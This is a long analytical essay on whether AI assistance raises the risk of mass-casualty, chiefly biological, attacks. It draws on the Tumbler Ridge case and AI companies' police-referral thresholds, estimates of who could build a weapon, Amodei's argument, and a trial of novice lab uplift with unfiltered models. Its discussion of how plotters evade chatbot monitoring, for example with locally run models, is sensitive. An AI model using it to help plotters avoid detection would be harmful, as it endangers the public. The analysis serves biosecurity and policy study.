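On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier without telling the police.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to a Canadian minister. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and human reviewers then examined it. They found a violation of the company's rules but no "credible and imminent planning", the standard for a referral at the time.

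The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who returned, but the company discovered a second account only after the shooter's name became public. A ban without a referral may therefore do little more than warn a user that the company is monitoring them.

OpenAI and the law firm Edelson disagree about who decided not to contact the police. Edelson, which has called on OpenAI to disclose what it knew, cites reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. Its *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff considered a referral, as CP24 (2026) reported, but denies that particular executives were involved.

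OpenAI has since relaxed its standard. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can treat the danger as credible and imminent. O'Leary says the new rules would have led OpenAI to report the account.

It is much harder to say whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had eight months to act, but they might have found no grounds for an arrest, and the effects of even a successful intervention might not have lasted. The case does show that automated detection is not enough by itself, because the software worked and the opportunity was lost when people had to decide what to do with the result.

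### Does a company have to tell the police?

The courts may soon decide whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the account. British Columbia sued the company and Sam Altman in September 2026. The case rests on a duty to warn that no court has ever applied to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Victims and their families have brought dozens of other lawsuits.

*OpenAI Suspended a Gun-Violence Account but Did Not Report It* (Jeong, 2026), a column by a South Korean lawyer, notes that OpenAI admits it banned the account and did not call the police. The plaintiffs still have to establish how specific the conversations were and whether a report would have prevented the attack. The law may also have required a report even though the account fell short of OpenAI's own standard for a referral.

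According to Jeong, no South Korean statute requires a private platform to report a plot to commit an ordinary violent crime. A company might still face a claim of negligence if it stays silent, or of breaking privacy law if it volunteers a user's conversations. Looking for threats can also increase a company's liability, because a court may expect more from a company that saw a warning than from one that never looked. That could discourage the monitoring that makes AI useful for detecting plots.

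For now, companies largely set their own standards for police referrals. OpenAI has published a general standard, but Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, says Anthropic made two referrals within six weeks without having published a threshold for either.

Lower thresholds for reporting users would catch more plotters but also send the police to more innocent people. Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed that it scanned conversations and might report some of them. The company said at the time that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. It has also said that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person.

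False alarms are an especially serious problem when a crime is very rare. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and that Righetti's estimate for people without scientific training, 0.01 per million a year, applies to all of them. Five users a year would be seriously trying to cause an epidemic. A system that wrongly flagged one harmless user in 100,000 would flag 5,000 people, or 1,000 for every real plotter. Human reviewers can dismiss many of these false alarms, but they would need to be extremely accurate to avoid overwhelming the police with mistaken reports.

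### Models that no company can watch

People can also download some AI models and run them on their own computers, in which case no company receives the conversation. The police may recover it if they seize the computer, but they need a reason to suspect its owner first.

Monitoring is therefore likely to work better against impulsive people than careful ones. A person capable of finishing a long, difficult weapons project is probably more careful than someone who types a threat in anger. Each publicized arrest may deter some plotters, but it may also persuade others to stop using the company's chatbot.

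If replacing accomplices with AI cut the chance of exposure from 35% to 12%, as in the earlier invented example, companies monitoring AI use would have to expose about 26% of the otherwise undetected plotters to restore the original rate. If half of those plotters ran models on their own computers, the companies would have to expose about 52% of the others. In either case, they would have to do it early enough for the police to act.

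The record of real attackers suggests that AI companies are a long way from reliably catching plotters who use their chatbots. Any monitoring evidently did not end Boko Haram's use of commercial chatbots, and a report to the police would have done little against an armed group that the Nigerian army was already fighting. The Palm Springs bomber's chat records helped investigators only after the bomb had gone off.

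## Does the rarity of attacks show a lack of will or a lack of means?

Even if the police stop half of all plots, they only halve the number of mass-casualty attacks, so attacks must be rare mainly for other reasons. Either few people want to carry one out, or most of those who want to cannot.

Writers draw opposite conclusions from the rarity of biological attacks. Transformer calls this rarity reassuring because the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, which suggests a lack of will. Gary Ackerman, Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek infer a lack of means in *Going Viral*, the lead article of CTC Sentinel's *The Biological Threat* (2022). They note that nobody is known to have carried out a successful mass-casualty attack with a contagious agent, and that only 11 small biological incidents had occurred since 2012. They think this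 shows how hard it is to acquire anything but the crudest biological weapon.

### Why counting attacks cannot settle it

If 100 people a decade try to carry out a mass-casualty attack in a country, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the country can expect one successful attack a century. It can expect the same if one person a decade tries with a 1 in 10 chance. In both cases, the chance of a decade without a successful attack is about 90%, so an observer can't tell from such a decade whether few people try or attempts rarely succeed.

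The difference matters if AI makes attackers more skilled. If it gives everyone who tries a 1 in 10 chance of success, the first country can expect 10 attacks a decade instead of one a century, while nothing changes in the second. To find out which country is more like the real world, researchers need evidence that fits one explanation better than the other.

| Evidence | If few people have the will | If few people have the means |
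|---|---|---|
| Completed attacks | Few | Few |
| Failed attempts | Few | Many |
| People who already have the skill | Almost none attack | Some attack |
| A weapon becomes easier to use | Little change | More attacks |

### Who has tried and failed?

The Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2019. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why COVID probably hasn't helped bioterrorists, despite fears* (2022), about 38 of them involved biological agents, and only three of those caused more than one casualty.

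That database leaves out plots that never reached an attack. A University of Maryland database cited by NDU Press (2018) includes them. It had recorded more than 517 cases since 1990 in which non-state actors sought or tried to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these, 107 involved biological agents, or about four a year worldwide.

Some groups clearly had the will but lacked the means. In the 1970s, a radical environmental group in Chicago called RISE wanted to wipe out humanity and repopulate the Earth with enlightened revolutionaries. Its members obtained several bacterial cultures, but they were mostly self-taught in microbiology, and police arrested the two leaders before they could hurt anyone. Ayman al-Zawahiri, a physician, oversaw al-Qaeda's biological program in the 1990s, and in 2014 Iraqi forces found thousands of files about biological warfare on an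 Islamic State detainee's laptop. Neither group succeeded, according to War on the Rocks.

Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore who has compared the two groups' programs, attributes the outcome mainly to a lack of technical capability and the difficulty of acquiring materials. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* supports this view, arguing that analysts overrate knowledge that can be written down and underrate tacit knowledge and the work of fitting the stages of a weapons program together. Revill and Jefferson agree that discussions of bioterrorism often neglect tacit knowledge, but they think information and communications technology has already eroded some of it. Their work therefore gives more support to the claim that difficulty has been a barrier than to the claim that it will remain one.

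These arguments explain why the groups that tried have failed, but not why so few have tried. Only four biological cases are recorded a year, most of them minor, compared with some 4,000 terrorist incidents. On the face of it, the record of failures looks more like the second imaginary country than the first.

### People rarely plan what they think they cannot do

However, difficulty can also reduce the number of attempts. Someone who would like to start a pandemic but has no idea how may never buy anything, tell anyone or appear in a database. The intent rate counts only people who would seriously try, so it excludes this person, who might be counted if the weapon were easier to make. The lack of will that researchers observe may therefore be partly a lack of means.

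Some plotters start out planning a chemical or biological attack and settle for a conventional one. Binder describes a British couple who planned an attack with ricin in 2016 and then switched to a bomb. Binder also thinks that many people who carried out successful conventional attacks may have first considered a chemical or biological one. Nobody has demonstrated this, but if it is true, the databases miss a good deal of interest in these weapons.

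Lone actors' behavior is also consistent with people choosing projects they think they can finish. *An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014) studied the pursuit of such weapons by individuals and small independent cells. In its figures, as cited by CTC Sentinel, 31% of cases in which a lone actor pursued a biological weapon ended in a release, compared with 19% for formal organizations. Lone actors succeeded more often because they mostly used unsophisticated agents. Pinson said at START's research discussion *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* that such people "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares". But the 31% may simply reflect which cases are detected, since a lone actor who gives up early is less likely than an organization to come to anyone's attention.

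If difficulty discourages people, AI could increase attacks both by making attackers more likely to succeed and by leading more people to try. Righetti accounts for the second effect by doubling the intent rate, except for trained biologists. The exception makes sense because people who can already do the work have less reason to be put off by its difficulty. The doubling is a guess, since no survey has measured how many more people would attempt mass murder if it were easier.

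People also respond to how hard they think a task is, which may differ from how hard it is. If a chatbot or news coverage exaggerates how useful the chatbot is, attempts could increase before successes do. A rise in failed attempts would then be an early sign of danger. In HSToday's *Artificial Intelligence, Ebola, and the Rising Threat of Jihadi Bioterrorism*, Steven Stalinsky recalls a retired US counterterrorism official's prediction that terrorists would probably fail several times before a major biological attack, which would give some warning. Stalinsky fears that AI will shorten this warning by reducing the experimentation an attacker needs.

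Technical difficulty is only one of the things that deter attackers, and a chatbot that teaches laboratory skills does not make a virus easier to aim or time. If most violent people reject biological weapons as uncontrollable, easier technical steps will tempt few of them. The argument that difficulty holds back many would-be attackers is strongest for people who want indiscriminate death, because they see the lack of control as an advantage or do not care about it.

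### Skilled people who do not attack

Trained biologists provide a better test, because technical difficulty should discourage them much less than it does other people. If many of them could make a weapon and almost none do, they must lack the will. As Steph Batalis told Transformer, "Having the skill set doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon."

The rarity of attacks is stronger evidence of a lack of will if many people have the skill to carry them out. Most biology PhDs do not work with viruses, so the 10,000 people who earn the degree each year could not all cause an epidemic. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes, and their answers differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

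Matt Sharkey of RAND, a US research organization, estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 of about 100,000 life science faculty members and doctoral students have the right skills and equipment. Adding the private sector could raise the number by half or even triple it, to between 9,000 and 30,000.

Michael Montague, a synthetic biologist, started with a larger group of 400,000 to 700,000 people, including some in industry, but ended up with only 40 to 70. Montague assumed that one person in ten has a crucial piece of know-how, one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and one person in a hundred can use a laboratory unsupervised for long enough. Multiplied together, these fractions leave one person in 10,000.

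The experts disagree less about skill than their totals suggest. Without the assumption about unsupervised access, Montague's count would be 4,000 to 7,000, which is close to the low end of Sharkey's. Much of the gap therefore comes from disagreement about detection risk, specifically whether colleagues would notice a long secret project. The experts also disagree about how hard one laboratory step is.

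Montague's figure may be too low because it treats the three requirements as independent. People with specialized know-how tend to work in laboratories with specialized equipment. If they all do, the equipment requirement excludes none of them, and the figure rises tenfold, to between 400 and 700.

Righetti's estimate is much higher, at 89,000 people who could engineer a virus, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000, in a model population of about 220 million. It includes people who do not already work in a suitable laboratory. Righetti assumes that about 20% of the 150,000 biology PhDs with laboratory training could do the laboratory work, along with 1% of 20 million science graduates and 0.1% of 200 million other people. That gives 30,000 biologists and 200,000 people from each of the other two groups, before subtracting those who would fail for practical reasons. The total therefore depends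 mostly on the two smaller percentages, which are very hard to check.

These counts determine how much we can learn from the absence of attacks. Suppose 20,000 Americans have had the ability to cause an epidemic for the past 25 years, none has tried, and any attempt would have been discovered. Those 500,000 person-years without an attempt would rule out, with 95% confidence, an intent rate above about 6 per million people a year. That limit is roughly a tenth of the US homicide rate, so the absence of attempts would be good evidence that capable people very rarely want mass death. But the limit is also 20 times Righetti's estimate for trained biologists, so 25 years without an attempt could not confirm a rate that low.

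If only 50 people have the ability, the same 25 years without an attack rule out only rates above about one attempt per 400 people per year. Hardly anyone believed that one biologist in 400 tries to start an epidemic each year, so on Montague's count the absence of attacks is almost no evidence about will.

Skilled people have sometimes turned to violence. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters was an anthrax researcher, and Binder finds that the very few sophisticated biological cases on record involved insiders with criminal motives. In May 2026 Indian investigators charged three men, including a Hyderabad doctor, over an alleged Islamic State-linked plot to poison crowds with ricin. HSToday reports that the doctor had allegedly set up a laboratory at home. The aim was not an epidemic, but if the allegations are true, a trained doctor wanted to kill large numbers of people.

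This evidence may also be a poor guide to how everyone else would behave. Years of training may select for people who are patient, employed and have a lot to lose, and an angry person without a career might use the same skill differently. Biologists could instead be more likely than others to intend an attack, as Righetti's higher intent rate for them implies, though widely available AI could narrow that difference by making everyone else aware that such a weapon is possible.

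### When weapons became easier to use

If a lack of means rather than a lack of will had been holding violent people back, attacks should have increased when they gained an easier way to kill.

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. In the 1880s Irish republicans used it to bomb railway stations and public buildings in Britain, and anarchists took it up in Europe and the United States. Dynamite seems to have led to more attacks, but Irish republicans were already willing to kill with explosives, and had killed about a dozen people with gunpowder in an attack on a London prison in 1867. The movements that adopted dynamite were also growing for political reasons, so it is hard to say how many of the bombings would have happened with older explosives. Miners and builders all over the world handled dynamite, but very few of them ever used it to kill anyone.

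The past rarity of vehicle attacks points more clearly to a lack of will. Cars and trucks had been common for decades before the attack in Nice in 2016, but almost nobody had driven one into a crowd. Similar attacks followed in Berlin, London and Barcelona within about a year, although vehicles had not become any easier to obtain or use. Jihadist propaganda had helped spread the idea. An easy method can go unused for decades if few people want to use it, but that can change quickly.

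Drones are the best recent example of a weapon that became cheaper and easier to use. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026 Briefing* (2026) counts 565 armed groups that carried out at least one drone attack between 2018 and 2025, and drone attacks rose by roughly 11,500% over that period.

These figures cover far more than terrorism. The 565 include militaries and criminal networks, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*. ASIS International's *Global Peacefulness Deteriorates* attributes about four in five of the recorded strikes to the war between Russia and Ukraine, so the 11,500% increase mostly reflects that interstate war. The number of groups is more informative because a single war cannot inflate it so easily. Vision of Humanity reports that the users include non-state groups that could not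 make precision strikes seven years earlier.

Drones are therefore good evidence that a lack of means was stopping many armed groups from making this kind of attack. But most of these groups were already fighting, so they had the will before they had drones. The figures do not show whether drones led peaceful people to become violent, or how many strikes replaced attacks the same groups would have made with rockets or bombs.

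Drones also suit the aims of most armed groups better than a contagious disease does. A group can aim a drone, see whether the attack worked and try again the next day. If AI made a virus as easy to produce as a drone is to buy, most of the 565 groups would still have good reasons not to release one, but the few that wanted to would be far more dangerous than any group with a drone.

### What did COVID-19 change?

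Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, a former British army officer who specialized in defense against biological and similar weapons, called COVID-19 a "huge neon advert" for anyone who wanted to cause harm. If violent people had neglected biological weapons only because they underestimated them, the pandemic should have increased their interest.

However, recorded plots and attacks did not surge. In data that run to June 2024, Binder finds no year after 2017 with more than 10 ideologically motivated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear events of any kind, including plots. Every recorded attack since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because some events become public only years later.

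Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek had expected the pandemic to discourage most terrorist groups. In a shorter version for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they add that rapid vaccine development might deter attackers by showing how quickly governments can respond. Their prediction was expert judgment rather than a measurement of what terrorists thought, but Binder's figures are consistent with it.

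Stalinsky, who runs the Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), presents evidence on the other side. MEMRI monitors extremist media and found that jihadists often discussed deliberately spreading the coronavirus during the pandemic. In April 2020 Tunisian authorities reportedly stopped a plot to infect members of the security forces, and in May an Islamic State magazine urged readers to infect unbelievers. HSToday also describes further jihadist talk of biological attacks in 2026. But MEMRI looks specifically for alarming material, and Stalinsky gives no count from before the pandemic for comparison, so the examples show that some jihadists liked the idea but not that more of them did than before.

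During the pandemic, anyone who caught COVID-19 had a contagious virus without needing any skill, money or equipment, so the technical barrier to spreading a disease on purpose almost disappeared. Very few people are known to have used this for terrorism, which suggests that few people want to carry out such attacks. The pandemic is an imperfect test, however, because infecting a few more people would have added little to the harm, and an attacker who wanted attention would hardly have been noticed.

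COVID-19 did not make the technical steps much easier for more dangerous diseases. Someone who wanted to build a weapon before 2020 but thought it impossible would probably still have thought so afterward. The lack of a surge therefore counts against the idea that terrorists had held back because they did not know what viruses can do, but it is consistent with technical difficulty having deterred them.

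### Why cybercrime is a poor guide

Cybercrime shows what can happen when AI helps people who already have a strong motive. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found AI was making attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. They exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked before.

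Attacks can increase substantially even if AI doesn't teach attackers to do anything new. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to help them pursue it on a larger scale.

The rise also came soon after a period of calm. On September 22, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Anyone who had concluded from this that attackers lacked the will or the means to use AI would have been wrong within weeks.

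Making attacks easier would not necessarily increase mass killing as much as it increases theft. Huge numbers of people would like to steal money, and many of them are willing to steal from strangers, so when theft gets easier, more people quickly take it up and existing thieves steal more often. Mass killing offers no comparable profit. If only one or two people a year have the motive, making attacks easier cannot lead to thousands of attempts unless it also gives many more people the motive.

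A cybercriminal also loses much less by failing. Someone who tries to break into 1,000 companies and fails 999 times may still make a profit, and can start again the same day from a country where the victims' police have no power. A person making a biological weapon may need months for one attempt and risks infection or arrest each time. AI can also carry out much of a cyberattack by itself because the work is done on computers, but a chatbot cannot do physical laboratory work for a novice at home.

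The cyber figures are useful partly because cyberattacks are frequent enough for a change to show up quickly. Mass-casualty attacks are too rare for that. If AI raised the annual chance of a successful biological attack tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the chance of a decade without one would fall only from 99% to 90%.

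## What happens if AI gives skill to people who already have the motive?

We can learn little about a new danger from many years without an attack, so people who worry about AI argue instead from who has the skill to kill on a mass scale and who has the motive. The computer scientist Bill Joy made an early version of this argument in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He observed that nuclear weapons required rare materials and secret information, and that chemical and biological weapons tended to require large programs. He feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require none of these, and would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups.

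In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei quotes Joy and uses the idea to answer the view that motive is the real limit.

### Amodei's argument

Killing on a mass scale takes both motive and ability. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a PhD in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. People like that rarely want to kill strangers. A disturbed loner may want to, and can carry out a school shooting, but can't make a virus. Amodei therefore thinks people who have the ability may be less likely than average to have the motive.

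Amodei accepts that there are exceptions, such as Ted Kaczynski, who was a mathematician, and Aum Shinrikyo. But none of them used a contagious agent, which he believes was beyond even their abilities.

AI could end this protection by guiding an average person through the work over weeks or months, as technical support helps someone fix a computer. The loner would then have the ability of a virologist who would never have wanted to carry out an attack. Amodei suspects that there are many malicious but otherwise average people. He thinks that if they all had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it.

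Amodei thinks the best objection is that such people might not use AI this way even if they could. A virus may infect whoever releases it, is hard to aim, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. The project would also take months, and most disturbed people may not have the patience.

Amodei answers that this is "very flimsy protection to rely on". A loner's motives can change for any reason or none, and ideological terrorists can be patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he writes that even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once", and he adds up the risk over millions of people and several years.

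Amodei's claim that the motive needs to arise only once holds only if the person who has it is likely to succeed. Suppose one person a decade makes a serious attempt, and AI raises the chance of success from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Nine decades in ten would still pass without a successful attack. With six attempts a decade, the chance of at least one success would rise from 6% to 47%. The risk is still alarming, but the motive probably has to arise several times unless AI makes success nearly certain.

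His answer about patience also changes the subject slightly, from a loner who lacks the discipline to acquire a skill to hijackers who had enough discipline to take flying lessons. AI matters most for people between these two types, who would work for months but could not learn the science without help, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

### Do skill and motive avoid each other?

The number of engineers in violent Islamist groups suggests that technical training and violence are not a rare combination. In *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, the sociologists Gambetta and Hertog found that among violent Islamists with degrees, engineers were three to four times as common as their share of university students in Islamic countries would predict. In a talk summarized in the Carnegie Endowment's *Engineers of Jihad* (2009), Hertog said that about 44% of the members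 of violent groups whose field of study was known had a background in engineering, and that members of radical groups in the Muslim world were four times as likely as the general population to have higher education.

These figures are evidence against the idea that education in general keeps people from violence. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about people who could make a virus, because engineers know little more about viruses than anyone else. Doctors are a closer comparison. *Insight Turkey*'s 2017 review of *Engineers of Jihad*, the book that grew out of this research, quotes the finding that doctors are less overrepresented than engineers in the Muslim world and not overrepresented at all in the Western sample. They are also more common than engineers among nonviolent Islamists. None of these findings cover biologists, and joining an armed group is very different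 from wanting to start an epidemic.

The pattern also depends on ideology. In *Engineers of jihad*, Gambetta and Hertog find no engineers among left-wing extremists, but social scientists and humanities students are prominent among them.

Gambetta and Hertog explain the engineers partly by a mindset and partly by relative deprivation, the frustration of people who get less from life than they had reason to expect. Relative deprivation fits Amodei's reasoning fairly well. Amodei thinks skilled people hold back because they have careers to lose, and in much of the Islamic world an engineering degree did not lead to the career graduates had expected. But if careers protect us, mass unemployment among scientists could remove that protection even if no chatbot taught anyone biology.

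Righetti's model assumes that trained biologists are ten times as likely as other science graduates to attempt an epidemic weapon. This seems to directly contradict Amodei, but Amodei may be talking about who wants to kill, and Righetti about who would try to do it with a virus.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one biologist in a million wants mass death, and 30% of those would try to make a virus because they know it is possible. Among other graduates, three in a million want mass death, but only 1% of those would try. Biologists would then be a third as likely to want mass death but ten times as likely to try to make a virus, so both writers would be right. If AI made the other graduates as confident as the biologists, their attempts would rise thirtyfold, far more than the doubling that Righetti allows for.

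How much does Amodei's argument depend on the correlation? Imagine a million people, of whom 100 have the motive and 10,000 have the skill.

| How likely skilled people are to have the motive | People with both today | People with both if AI gives everyone the skill | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as likely as average | 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 times |
| As likely as average | 1 | 100 | 100 times |
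| Four times as likely as average | 4 | 100 | 25 times |

The last column varies widely, but the final number of dangerous people is always 100. Amodei's argument therefore still holds if he is wrong about the correlation. It requires only that skill is uncommon among people with the motive and that AI can supply it.

The bottom row creates a different problem for him. If people with both skill and motive are already fairly common, something other than a lack of skill must explain why they haven't attacked. They might prefer bombs, for example, in which case giving the same skill to others would do less harm than the table suggests.

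### Insiders

The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters, Bruce Ivins, worked at a US Army laboratory. He died in 2008 before any trial, and Amodei writes only that Ivins "seems to have" been responsible. If the FBI was right, the case shows that an employer's screening and the rewards of a long, respected career can both fail to stop an attack. One such case in decades is still consistent with Amodei's view that people with both the skill and the motive are rare.

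A chatbot that teaches beginners would have added little to what Ivins knew. AI could still matter for people like him if it let them attempt something larger, which Amodei also fears. *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI will help experts sooner than it helps novices, and that helping experts is more dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that training and AI work well together because people with some university biology can ask more precise questions than novices and judge the answers better.

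On the other hand, there are far more novices than experts. By Righetti's figures, AI would add 120,000 people capable of the laboratory work if it enabled every trained biologist to succeed, and 200,000 if it only raised science graduates' success rate from 1% to 2%. However, if biologists are ten times as likely to try, the 120,000 biologists would produce six times as many attempts as the 200,000 graduates. Whether experts or novices deserve more attention therefore depends heavily on a guess about how likely each group is to try.

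Insiders also tend to be better at avoiding detection. Amodei notes that skilled attackers such as Kaczynski are hard to catch because they are intelligent and capable. An AI that gives a loner a virologist's scientific ability does not necessarily give them a virologist's self-control, so someone who boasts to friends may keep boasting.

### How long would an attacker keep trying?

The objection about patience is easier to test than most claims about motive, because there is some evidence on how long people keep trying. Righetti looked at how long past bomb plots and biological plots took to prepare, surveyed experts and superforecasters, and checked the results against studies of diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. From this, Righetti estimated that the number of people still trying halves each time the duration doubles. Of those who put in a month, 32% would last three months,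 16% six months and 8% a year.

The forecasters in the survey typically answered that 15% of attackers would keep going for six months and 5% for a year. The past plots suggest a higher share at six months, 37% to 64%, but plotters who gave up in the first few weeks are the least likely to appear in any record.

The forecasters also estimated how likely a science graduate would be to succeed after a given amount of effort. The median answers were 0.8% for three months, 3.5% for six months and 7% for a year. Combining the two sets of estimates shows who the successful attackers would be. Here is a simplified version of the sum for 10,000 science graduates who have already spent a month on the project, a number chosen only to avoid fractions of a person:

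| When they stop | Would-be attackers | Chance of success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 3 months | 6,800 | treated as zero | 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 1,600 | 0.8% | 13 |
| 6 to 12 months | 800 | 3.5% | 28 |
| After 12 months | 800 | 7% | 56 |

The 16% who last at least six months account for about 87% of the successes. Righetti's own calculation gives 85%, including 63% from those who last at least a year. If these estimates are roughly right, impatience prevents most of the attacks that novices might otherwise carry out, and Amodei's best objection is good. But the estimates are shaky, because the forecasters' answers about laboratory success differed by several orders of magnitude.

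AI could help impatient people succeed by shortening the work. If it halved the time needed, so that three months of effort achieved what six months did before, the same calculation would give about 194 successes instead of 97. On this curve, half as many people remain each time the duration doubles, so halving the duration doubles the number who last long enough. By the same rule, a tenfold increase in successes would require cutting the time to a tenth, such as from a year to about five weeks.

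Even with the time halved, 58% of the successes would come from people willing to work for six months or more. Righetti concludes that AI would not raise novices' overall success much unless it made a large difference within the first three to six months, and calls that a comparatively high threshold.

AI might also make people more patient by encouraging them, though it could make failure more frustrating if it promised too much.

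### What happened when novices tried the laboratory work

The best evidence on how much AI helps beginners comes from a randomized trial run by the research group Active Site and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, including Righetti, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone on tasks representing the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

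All the participants could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. This was surprising given how well the models did on written tests. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

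The result doesn't show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. It had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of its members got through. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner.

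Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested a doubling or tripling in several relevant areas. The trial's range includes a doubling but not a tripling.

Nine of the 153 novices finished the core tasks, most of them without AI, after at most 156 hours in a laboratory and no teaching beyond safety and the use of chatbots. That is a higher success rate than the forecasters' 0.8% for three months of effort. The comparison favors the novices, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let them do the tasks separately. Still, cell culture went much better than expected in both groups, even though biologists usually learn it from a mentor. Jia, Bostock, Mak and four other scientists at the biosecurity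 organization SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that relying on attackers' inexperience is risky.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Some readers took the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on skills a chatbot cannot teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, examined this claim in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) by reading the AI group's conversations and notebooks. They focused on one task that required participants to make some choices at a computer before doing anything by hand.

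Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 60 people who began the task went into their final attempt with a plan that could have worked. The original analysis had suggested that 56 made the right choices, which made poor hands-on skill seem to be the main problem. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but 21% of the 56. The AI models had often given incorrect advice, and the 2026 models that the team tested no longer made several of the same mistakes.

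If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. The gain would probably be smaller, since the people who found the right plan despite bad advice may also have been better at the hands-on work. This was also only one of the core tasks. Even so, the reanalysis attributes part of the failure to bad advice rather than poor hands-on skill. AI has trouble helping with hands-on skill, but its advice has since improved.

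Models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, find that many biology tests have become too easy to be informative, and that recent gains are mostly in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data, which is messy and was left out of earlier tests. It reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that the models still fall short in some areas.

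However, success on computer-based tasks has been a poor predictor of success in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. The laboratory trial showed no comparable advantage. No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models yet, so the current effect on hands-on work is unknown, though it is probably larger than it was in 2025.

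*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that forecasters would associate a finding of fivefold uplift for novices with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If they expected the risk from novices to grow fivefold and the rest to stay the same, they must think novices account for about a quarter of the risk today.

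### Would the impatient get through?

The trial is weak evidence about patience, because Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour and gave a bonus for finishing. Of the 153 participants, 128 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. On Righetti's curve, about half of would-be attackers would have quit within two months. The participants also didn't have to find a place to work, pay for it or worry about the police, as an attacker would.

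Hong and colleagues' study provides a little evidence on speed. The six days saved in growing cells are about a tenth of the eight weeks, and the study found no significant difference in speed on the other tasks. If AI took a tenth off an entire weapons project, Righetti's curve would imply about 11% more successes, which is far too small an increase for most impatient people to succeed. Better advice could save much more time, since a person who begins with the wrong plan may lose weeks before finding out.

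People with AI and people without it reported similar effort and frustration. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A would-be attacker might therefore start because AI seems likely to help, then give up after discovering how much work remains.

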